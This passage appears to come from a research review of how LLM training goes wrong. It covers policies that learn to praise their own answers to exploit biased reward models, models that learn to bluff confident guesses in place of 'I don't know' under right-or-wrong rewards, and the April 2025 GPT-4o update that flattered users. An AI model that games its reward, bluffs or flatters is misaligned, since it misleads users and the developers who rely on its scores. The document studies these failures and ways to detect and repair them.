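The policy that learned to praise itself had the lowest IFBench score, almost 10 points below clean training, but the highest Arena-Hard score in the table. A developer who chose a policy by Arena-Hard alone would have picked it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may like the same features as the planted bias. That is plausible, but the results after training on HealthBench don't fit it well:

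| Policy | HealthBench | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Clean training | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Lexical bias | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Tone bias | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Self-praise bias | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

Here the self-praise policy had the lowest Arena-Hard score. Either the judge gives higher scores to only some kinds of self-praise, or differences of 2 points on this benchmark are partly noise. The tables give no margins of error. All the IFBench scores are consistent with a test of 300 prompts. If the test was that size, chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points between two policies. The self-praise gap is larger than that, but the 6-point gaps for the lexical and format biases are not. Both policies scoring lower is better evidence that these two biases did damage than either result alone.

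### When a task score registers an exploit

A task score falls when the exploit interferes with the skill being tested. If a prompt asks for exactly three sentences, adding a fourth that praises the answer makes the response wrong, but adding the same sentence after a math solution doesn't change the score under an exact-answer check. By odds ratio, self-praise was the feature most associated with unsuccessful answers early in training, and it later produced the largest losses on both datasets, 9.6 points on IFBench and 11.3 on HealthBench. Features that fit more easily into good answers lowered scores by 3 to 6 points. With six runs, this is only suggestive, but it implies that task scores are least sensitive to exploits that coexist with competent work, as flattery often can.

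The test also needs to be close to what the policy trained on. All six hacked policies scored below clean training on the benchmark closest to their training data, while their Arena-Hard scores rose in some cases and fell in others. DeepSeek's run is a partial exception, since its score fell on Codeforces, which is far from the everyday requests that the helpfulness model learned to judge. Training hard enough against a bad reward may damage a policy so broadly that scores fall even on distant tests, as the collapse in Lai and colleagues' experiment also suggests. A developer who waits for such a collapse will miss milder exploitation.

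The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Developers usually compare a trained policy with the same model before training, which combines two effects:

$$\text{trained} - \text{untrained} = \underbrace{(\text{clean} - \text{untrained})}_{\text{effect of sound training}} + \underbrace{(\text{trained} - \text{clean})}_{\text{effect of the bias}}.$$

For the lexical bias on HealthBench, this gives $+1.6 = 4.6 - 3.0$. The score rose from 42.8 to 44.4, so the run would look like a modest success in a before-and-after comparison, even though the bias removed about two-thirds of the available gain. The tone bias removed almost all of it, and the score still ended 0.4 points above the untrained model's.

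Comparing against the untrained model can also overstate the damage from a bias. On WritingBench, the same lexical policy scored 0.5 points below the untrained model, but clean training alone lowered the score by 0.4, so the bias accounts for only 0.1 of the drop.

Outside an experiment, a developer can't train the clean version without knowing which bias to remove. The most practical substitute is to score the policy on the same benchmark at many checkpoints and compare the results, as DeepSeek did with Codeforces. This works best for exploits that spread late, such as self-praise, because the policy has hundreds of steps to improve first. The tone bias on HealthBench took hold by step 68, which leaves very little clean training to compare against.

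## Right-or-wrong grading and the loss of honest uncertainty

Training can make a model less honest even when the judge makes no mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rule-based math checkers have a precision of 0.99 or higher, meaning that at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. But the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know", so a policy can learn to state guesses as facts. The reward rule causes this problem, so even a perfect checker would not prevent it, and an audit of the checker's errors would not reveal it.

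### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose the policy's best answer to a question has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{answer}] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{abstain}] = 0.$$

Guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is strictly better whenever $p$ is above zero.

In GRPO, right-or-wrong grading discourages abstention through the group average. Suppose the policy gives 16 answers to one problem, of which 4 are right, 8 are wrong and 4 are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25, so training reinforces each right answer by 0.75 and discourages each of the others by 0.25 (before any rescaling), whether it is a confident error or an honest abstention. If none of the 16 is right, every answer scores zero and the problem has no effect, but the habit of always answering can carry over from problems the policy sometimes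 solves.

Now let a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points. Answering beats abstaining when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. This threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. In the group of 16, a penalty of 1 makes the average reward −0.25, so training now reinforces the abstentions by 0.25 and discourages the wrong answers by 0.75.

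### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

In an invented example, a model gets 100 questions. It answers 60, 54 of them correctly, and abstains on the other 40. Right-or-wrong training then teaches it to guess on those 40 without teaching it any new facts, and a quarter of the guesses are right.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 54% | 64% |
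| Abstention rate | 40% | 0% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 10% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers out of all questions not answered correctly) | 13% | 100% |
| Net score (right minus wrong, per 100 questions) | 48 | 28 |

An ordinary leaderboard shows only the first row, which improved by 10 points while the number of wrong answers rose from 6 to 36.

The metrics in the other rows take almost no extra work, since the grader only has to count abstentions separately from errors. But each can mislead. A model can get a hallucination rate of zero by never answering, and it can lower its error rate among attempts by answering only the easiest questions. In the net score, extra right answers can offset extra wrong ones.

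*Calibration* measures whether stated confidence matches results. Of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. A common summary sorts $N$ answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\big|.$$

If the model in the example claimed 90% confidence in its 40 guesses, the gap for that group would be 65 points. A model that is right 70% of the time and always claims 70% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to trust. The Brier score, $(c-y)^2$ for confidence $c$ and a result $y$ of 1 or 0, measures both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its expected value is lowest when $c$ equals the true probability of being right, so a reward based on it favors honest confidence.

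A tester can also ask questions that have no answer, such as a math problem with a missing number. People have to confirm that these questions are unanswerable, and the test needs to include similar questions that can be answered, or a model that refuses everything will get full marks.

### What benchmarks reward

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge that grades on a scale, but its rubric may still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. A model that always admits uncertainty will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses.

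They argue that adding a few honesty benchmarks would not change this, because the main benchmarks would still penalize models for abstaining. They propose writing a confidence threshold $t$ into the instructions of existing tests, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for each wrong answer. (They list a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A tester could then compare a model's accuracy and error rates across thresholds without asking it to state a probability.

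They expect pretraining alone to produce some false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, for example, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They use grading to explain why such errors survive post-training. They support this explanation with a count of benchmarks and a proof about a test-taker's best strategy, neither of which measures how much pursuing benchmark scores changed any particular model.

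Announcing a penalty for wrong answers also does little to make already-trained models abstain. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) prompted 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, with a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and the option to abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 25, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time averages $0.9 - 25 \times 0.1 = -1.6$ points per question, while one that always abstains gets 0.

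### Math training and unanswerable questions

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the loss of honest uncertainty directly. They trained three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model with PPO on about 40,000 competition math problems, using a rule-based reward. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable math problems and on factual questions with no answer, such as where all aliens are located.

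Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward. The other three models ended at 0 or 1% on that set. Refusal rates were modest before training, and training eliminated most of the refusals.

The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by deleting or blurring key information. The reward was 1 for refusing these and 0 for refusing an ordinary problem:

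| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems, standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems | Change in GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | −2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | −5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | Fell slightly |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | None |

The smallest model needed a 30% share before it learned to refuse. MATH-500 scores did not change for the three Qwen models, though leaked questions make the benchmark a weak test of those models. All four models lost 3 to 10 points on AMC 23, a math competition.

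The three larger models rose to refusing between 70 and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable questions in the test were math, so a model that had started refusing every factual question would have produced the same result.

The new reward also still favors guessing when a problem is clearly answerable. If the policy assigns probability $q$ to a problem being unanswerable, refusing earns $q$ on average and guessing earns $(1-q)p$, where $p$ is the chance that its guess is correct if the problem is answerable. For a clearly answerable problem, $q$ is near zero, so guessing earns more. This training therefore mainly teaches the policy to recognize unanswerable problems, rather than to admit when it can't solve an answerable one.

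### Predicting when a model learns to bluff

Sometimes a checker can confirm only one of two possible verdicts. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked small models whether a Python function was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to give an input on which the function failed, which a program could confirm. Tests can never prove a function correct, so the answer "correct" earned a fixed reward of 0.3 on every program, even when it was a bluff about a buggy one. The checker judged each proposed input properly, but the reward, by design, also gave credit for an unchecked claim.

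Let $b$ be the reward for the unchecked claim, $r$ the reward for a valid counterexample, and $p$ the share of the model's counterexamples that work. In a GRPO group of $n$ answers to a buggy program, $k$ of them bluffs, the expected advantage of a bluff is

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr).$$

Training therefore favors honest attempts when $pr/b > 1$. A developer can measure $p$ before training. It was 0.735 for one coding model with 3 billion parameters, so a valid counterexample had to earn more than $0.3/0.735 \approx 0.41$. These are that model's results after 100 steps:

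| $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2.0 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.0 | 93% | 45% |

At 1.25, the share of buggy programs called buggy first fell to zero and then began to recover. It fell because the model also trains on correct programs, and learning to answer "correct" on those spills over to the buggy ones. Accounting for this spillover, honesty rises when approximately $\tilde p\,r/b > 1 + \kappa$, where $\tilde p$ is the success rate on programs whose verdict is still in doubt and $\kappa$ measures the spillover, which shrinks as the model's answers on correct programs settle. At 3.0, the spillover ran the other way, and the model called more than half of the correct programs buggy.

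Whether a task score would reveal the bluffing depends on how many of the test programs are correct. Half of them were buggy in this test, so the collapsed model's overall accuracy fell from 73% to 50%. If 90% had been correct, its accuracy would have risen from about 79% to 90%.

Bottman and Oblomkov also compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, as often as the checker would have rewarded the starting model. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from given rules. With $pr/b$ starting at 0.95, honesty fell at first in all eight runs. The four runs with the checker recovered to 68 to 85% honest verdicts, while the four with the lottery ended at 0 or 1%. Only the checker rewarded better attempts, and the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough to raise $pr/b$ above 1.

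In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training could still tell the two kinds of statement apart. The models still represented the distinction internally but had stopped reporting it, which is the best reason to call this bluffing rather than a loss of ability.

Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which the study defines as at most 20% honest verdicts. This is a useful rule, but the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results rest on one run.

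### Rewarding hesitation

The most direct repair is to put the penalty into training. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty on the harder problems in MATH:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 89% | 11.4% | Almost never | 88.6% |
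| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | Up to 6% | About 93% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about one point. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would still pick the first row. The heavier penalty is a worse choice unless errors are very harmful, because it cut right answers by about 25 points while cutting wrong answers by only another 3.5.

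The team also trained a single model on a mixture of penalties, with each prompt stating the penalty that applied. Its abstention rate differed by only 8 points between the lowest and highest stated penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. This is a problem for the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, which works best if one model can adjust to the threshold in its instructions.

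Too large a penalty makes the model useless. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but this fell to 10% by step 300.

The bluffing threshold helps explain this. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward doesn't affect GRPO, because the group average also rises by $\lambda$. "I don't know" then always earns $\lambda$ and a right answer earns $1+\lambda$, so abstaining replaces bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on GSM8K with a model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the threshold at a penalty of $0.701/0.299 \approx 2.34$. At four times that penalty, the model abstained on at least 99% of test problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94%, because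 training soon raised its accuracy enough to make answering worthwhile.

A penalty for wrong answers does not guarantee honest uncertainty. A model that responds "I don't know" to questions it could answer correctly is also misreporting its uncertainty, and a low error rate won't reveal this.

### How current models score

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall and reports accuracy, hallucination rate and net score. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between those two figures means that about 12% of its answers are wrong and about 9% are partial answers or abstentions. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

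Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Their net scores are at most 64, which, with so few errors, implies an accuracy of at most about 65%. They have less knowledge than Fable 5.2 or attempt fewer questions, but they very rarely give a wrong answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, so this rate is a poor measure of a model's knowledge.

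These scores have improved quickly. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, giving barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

Some recent releases have followed the pattern in the invented example. Claude Fable 5 had 65% accuracy and a net score of 43. Its successor, Fable 5.1, had 67% accuracy but the same net score, because wrong answers rose from about 22% to 24% and canceled the gain. Anthropic reports the same pattern for Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 gained 7 points on AA-Omniscience over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. These results don't establish that right-or-wrong rewards were the cause, because the models went through many kinds of training.

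### The case that RLVR need not harm honesty

RLVR also makes models more accurate, which can outweigh the loss of abstentions in a model that rarely abstained before training. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's GSM8K runs, with a penalty too small to encourage abstention, accuracy on attempted training problems rose from 71% to 79%. The model had abstained on only about 2% of problems before training, so it made fewer false claims overall. The change in confident errors depends on how many abstentions become wrong guesses and how many wrong answers become right ones.

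The repairs also use the same automatic checks as ordinary RLVR. A small penalty removed nearly half of the errors on MATH, and making 10% of the problems unanswerable restored refusals in three of four models. On the logic task, where a program can check a proof of either verdict, Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with rewards only for valid proofs. Between 90 and 99.5% of those models' verdicts were honest throughout.

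This is good evidence that the harm is avoidable, at least in small models on tasks with an answer key. It is weaker evidence about ordinary practice, because all of these repairs require a developer to change the reward or the training data, and a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to do so. The strictest repair, rewarding only what a program can prove, cannot be used for many useful claims. For example, a code reviewer that got no reward for an unproven "correct" would have no incentive to approve a sound program.

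## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, partly on user ratings of answers. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest account of how the update passed the company's checks.

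The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, as a quick fix, the company edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### A new reward from user ratings

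OpenAI trains ChatGPT models on several reward signals at once. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. The weight on each signal shapes the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next.

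Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how two changes can be harmless separately but not together. Suppose that agreeing with a mistaken user costs an answer 1 point on the primary reward and gains it 2 points on user ratings:

| Change | Weight on primary reward | Weight on user ratings | Net reward for agreeing |
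|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Add user ratings | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Weaken the primary reward | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.3 |

Training discourages agreement in the first three rows and encourages it in the last. A developer who tested each change alone would not see the problem.

The account is OpenAI's own and doesn't include training runs that leave out one change at a time, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Researchers can isolate that effect only in more artificial settings, such as training on feedback from simulated users. The ratings also contain real information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the rollback, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

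### What the release checks found

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed prompts for math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
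| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No separate result published |
| Small user trial | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the release process had no such test | None |

Math and coding tests were unlikely to expose flattery, but the offline tests also covered behavior, and OpenAI reports that those results looked especially good. Adding more behavior tests would therefore not have been enough unless one measured sycophancy. OpenAI published no scores, so it is unclear whether the math and coding results rose or stayed level.

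The expert testers came closest to finding the problem, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process.

OpenAI then had to choose between favorable measurements and a few testers' unease. It released the update because trial users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless. Without that figure, it is hard to judge how much weight to give a vague objection.

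### Why users' approval was poor evidence

The trial measured almost the same thing that training had rewarded. If users tend to approve of responses that agree with them, a policy trained on their approval learns to agree more, and then scores higher in a trial based on approval.

In another invented example, two versions of a model each have 1,000 conversations. In 900 of them, the versions are equally good, and 60% of users click thumbs-up for each. In the other 100, the user describes a bad plan. The old version points out the flaw, and 40% of those users click thumbs-up. The new version praises the plan, and 70% do. The overall thumbs-up rate rises from 58% to 61%, entirely because of the conversations in which the new version gives worse advice.

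A larger trial would only make OpenAI more certain of the 3-point gain. To reveal the fault, the trial would need a measurement that doesn't depend on the user's immediate approval. An independent reader could check whether the advice was sound, or OpenAI could ask users weeks later how the plan turned out.

Usage statistics have a similar weakness, because people may keep returning to a model they are attached to. When OpenAI replaced its earlier models with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* takes their objections as a sign that even users without AI-related delusions can form powerful bonds with a model.

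User feedback was among the signals that led OpenAI to start withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. Users' reactions can reveal sycophancy when enough of them recognize it and object. OpenAI concluded that the signals from its trial were not detailed enough to show the sycophancy, which does not imply that users always prefer flattery.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems, including deception and unreliability, block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model early.

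OpenAI published the first major results in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next flagship model. On a fixed set of prompts likely to elicit sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

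These figures call for some caution because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If the same grader produced both the reward and the test result, the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery the grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises this concern and warns that users may be less likely to notice subtler flattery. It also calls the reduction in obvious flattery a large short-term improvement. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but they too warn that a policy may exploit errors in the detector used to apply it.

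The score on the fixed prompts fell by 64%, close to the 69% and 75% reductions in live traffic, so the improvement wasn't confined to a few test prompts. But if the same grader made both measurements, both would leave out any flattery it failed to detect.

Later system cards put more emphasis on related harms. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduced tests of emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated user holds long conversations with the model and a grader marks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies. That card's safety section has no part on sycophancy, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's next models. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported improvements on emotional reliance, mental health and deception, but its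 sections on model safety, health, hallucination and alignment contain no sycophancy score.

A test of emotional reliance doesn't replace a test of sycophancy. A model could praise a bad business plan or accept a false historical claim without encouraging users to depend on it. OpenAI may still run sycophancy tests before each release, since it promised to use them but didn't promise to publish the scores. But outsiders can't use these cards to tell whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

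The August 2026 card also shows that offline tests and live results can disagree. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.967 for the previous ChatGPT model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies to real users, released the model and said it would investigate the difference. These live results are better evidence than the 2025 trial's because OpenAI counted bad replies rather than user approval. But serious cases are rare in ordinary traffic, so a small live trial could miss an increase that a deliberately difficult test detects.

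### Four definitions of sycophancy

Researchers have built several public benchmarks for sycophancy, each of which gives the user a different way to put pressure on the model:

- SycophancyEval, by Sharma and colleagues, includes factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user challenges the model's answer by asking "Are you sure?".
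- Perez and colleagues' tests begin with a user describing their background and beliefs. The user then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language-processing research. The score is the share of choices that match the user's views, so a model that ignored those views would score about 50%.
- SycEval presents math and medical questions, then disputes the model's answers with increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which cites a source. *Regressive* sycophancy means giving up a right answer for a wrong one.
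- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice. Its main measures are whether the reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. Another part asks for a verdict on disputes from an online forum whose members had already decided who was at fault.

SycEval can separate a harmful change of answer from a useful correction because it has an answer key, which the opinion tests lack. Agreeing with a user's politics may or may not be a fault. ELEPHANT covers the kind of conversation that went wrong in ChatGPT, but a reply can validate someone's feelings and still give good advice.

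### A bias in the comparisons

The incident suggests that training on people's preferences causes sycophancy. In their February 2026 paper, Shapira and colleagues make a more precise argument, that preference training amplifies a bias already present in people's comparisons. They define a policy's sycophancy as its average agreement with users whose stated or implied belief is false:

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{false}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\big].$$

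$D_{\text{false}}$ is a set of prompts that convey a false belief, and $A(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer endorses that belief and 0 if it doesn't. The definition is meant to exclude mistakes a model would make even if the user had expressed no view.

A reward model can learn to favor agreement only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each prompt, the team measures the bias in these comparisons by averaging the log-odds of people's choices:

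$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right].$$

If the reward model can match people's choices exactly, it gives agreeing answers a higher average score if and only if $B$ is positive. When $B$ is positive, even light optimization makes agreement more common.

$B$ gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones, so it can favor a different answer from the one people usually choose. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons, but choose the correction 99% of the time in a tenth. $B$ is then about −0.09, so the reward model favors correction on average, even though most of the comparisons lean toward agreement.

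The team also conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to favor an answer that shares it. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings work this way. The team didn't test this conjecture, but if it is right, hiring independent raters would produce less sycophantic reward models than collecting users' own votes.

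### Tracing sycophancy through training

A November 2026 study challenges the idea that preference training is the main cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three benchmarks on checkpoints from each stage of training for three small open models. These are the sycophancy scores in percent. "Base" is the model before it learned from example answers:

| Benchmark and model | Base | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final |
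|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
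| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Before that training, every model already had at least 92% of its final score. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly develops earlier, and that developers should also look for it in pretraining text and example answers.

The results differ by benchmark, though. On ELEPHANT, sycophancy rose sharply when the models learned from example answers and changed little with preference training. On SycEval, the base models were the most sycophantic, so learning from examples appears to have reduced sycophancy. That effect depends on the starting point. SmolLM3 had an additional stage of training between the base model and the examples, after which its SycEval score was only 24.5%, and learning from examples then more than doubled it.

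The Perez results support the study's conclusion less strongly than the 92% figure suggests. Tülu 3's score rose by 21.4 points between the base and final models, and preference training accounts for 7.2 of those points, about a third. Preference training also nearly halved the share of answers that disagreed with the user, from 15.2% to 8.0%. Dividing one high score by another makes such changes look small, especially when a neutral score is 50%.

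OLMo 3's largest increase on the Perez tests, 11.7 points, came in its last training stage, which used verifiable rewards. This is a reason not to assume that automatic checks prevent sycophancy. But the study doesn't show which part of that stage caused the increase, and SmolLM3 had no such stage for comparison.

### Evidence from the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They compared each final model's internal activity when it chose the answer that matched a user's views with its activity when it chose the other answer. The average difference gave them a direction associated with agreement. Pushing a model in this direction made its written answers more sycophantic, although the effect on OLMo 3 was too small to distinguish from chance. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated the same direction.

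Example answers and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, while preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference comparisons, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family consisted of example answers. The team takes this as a sign that most exposure to sycophancy happens before preference training.

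Counting examples is a rough way to measure influence, because preference training acts on the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones on the agreement direction. This is the kind of bias Shapira and colleagues describe, though its effect on the benchmarks was modest.

The example answers may also have inherited sycophancy, because many of them came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence. Preference training could therefore be a minor cause of sycophancy in each of these three pipelines and still be an important one across the industry.

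### How far the two studies conflict

Shapira and colleagues explain when preference training increases sycophancy, while Yang and colleagues estimate its effect on sycophancy in three models. The theory doesn't predict an increase in every case, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favored correction on most prompts. Mixed results across nine comparisons are consistent with that, although the same paper also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version before it.

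The theory also implies that preference training has less room to act on a policy that already agrees most of the time. If $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the user, the change in that share is

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing and the correcting answers, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.075 at $p = 0.918$, SmolLM3's Perez score before preference training. A small change from that score may mean that earlier training had left little room for an increase, not that the preference data were unbiased.

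Neither study reproduces what OpenAI did. The open models were trained with DPO or a related method on fixed comparisons, while GPT-4o was trained on a live mixture of rewards that included its users' ratings. So the finding that preference training added little to SmolLM3 is weak evidence about a new thumbs-up reward in ChatGPT. One failed update at OpenAI also doesn't show that preference training is the usual source of sycophancy.

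### When agreement is appropriate

Part of the disagreement comes from counting all agreement as a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. Using an LLM judge, they examined whether people prefer the more agreeable of two answers in three public datasets. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less so:

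| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserve agreement. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, though, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored correction. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, so the contrast fits the conjecture about people rating their own conversations. But the datasets also differ in prompts and instructions, and the researchers didn't train any models on these comparisons.

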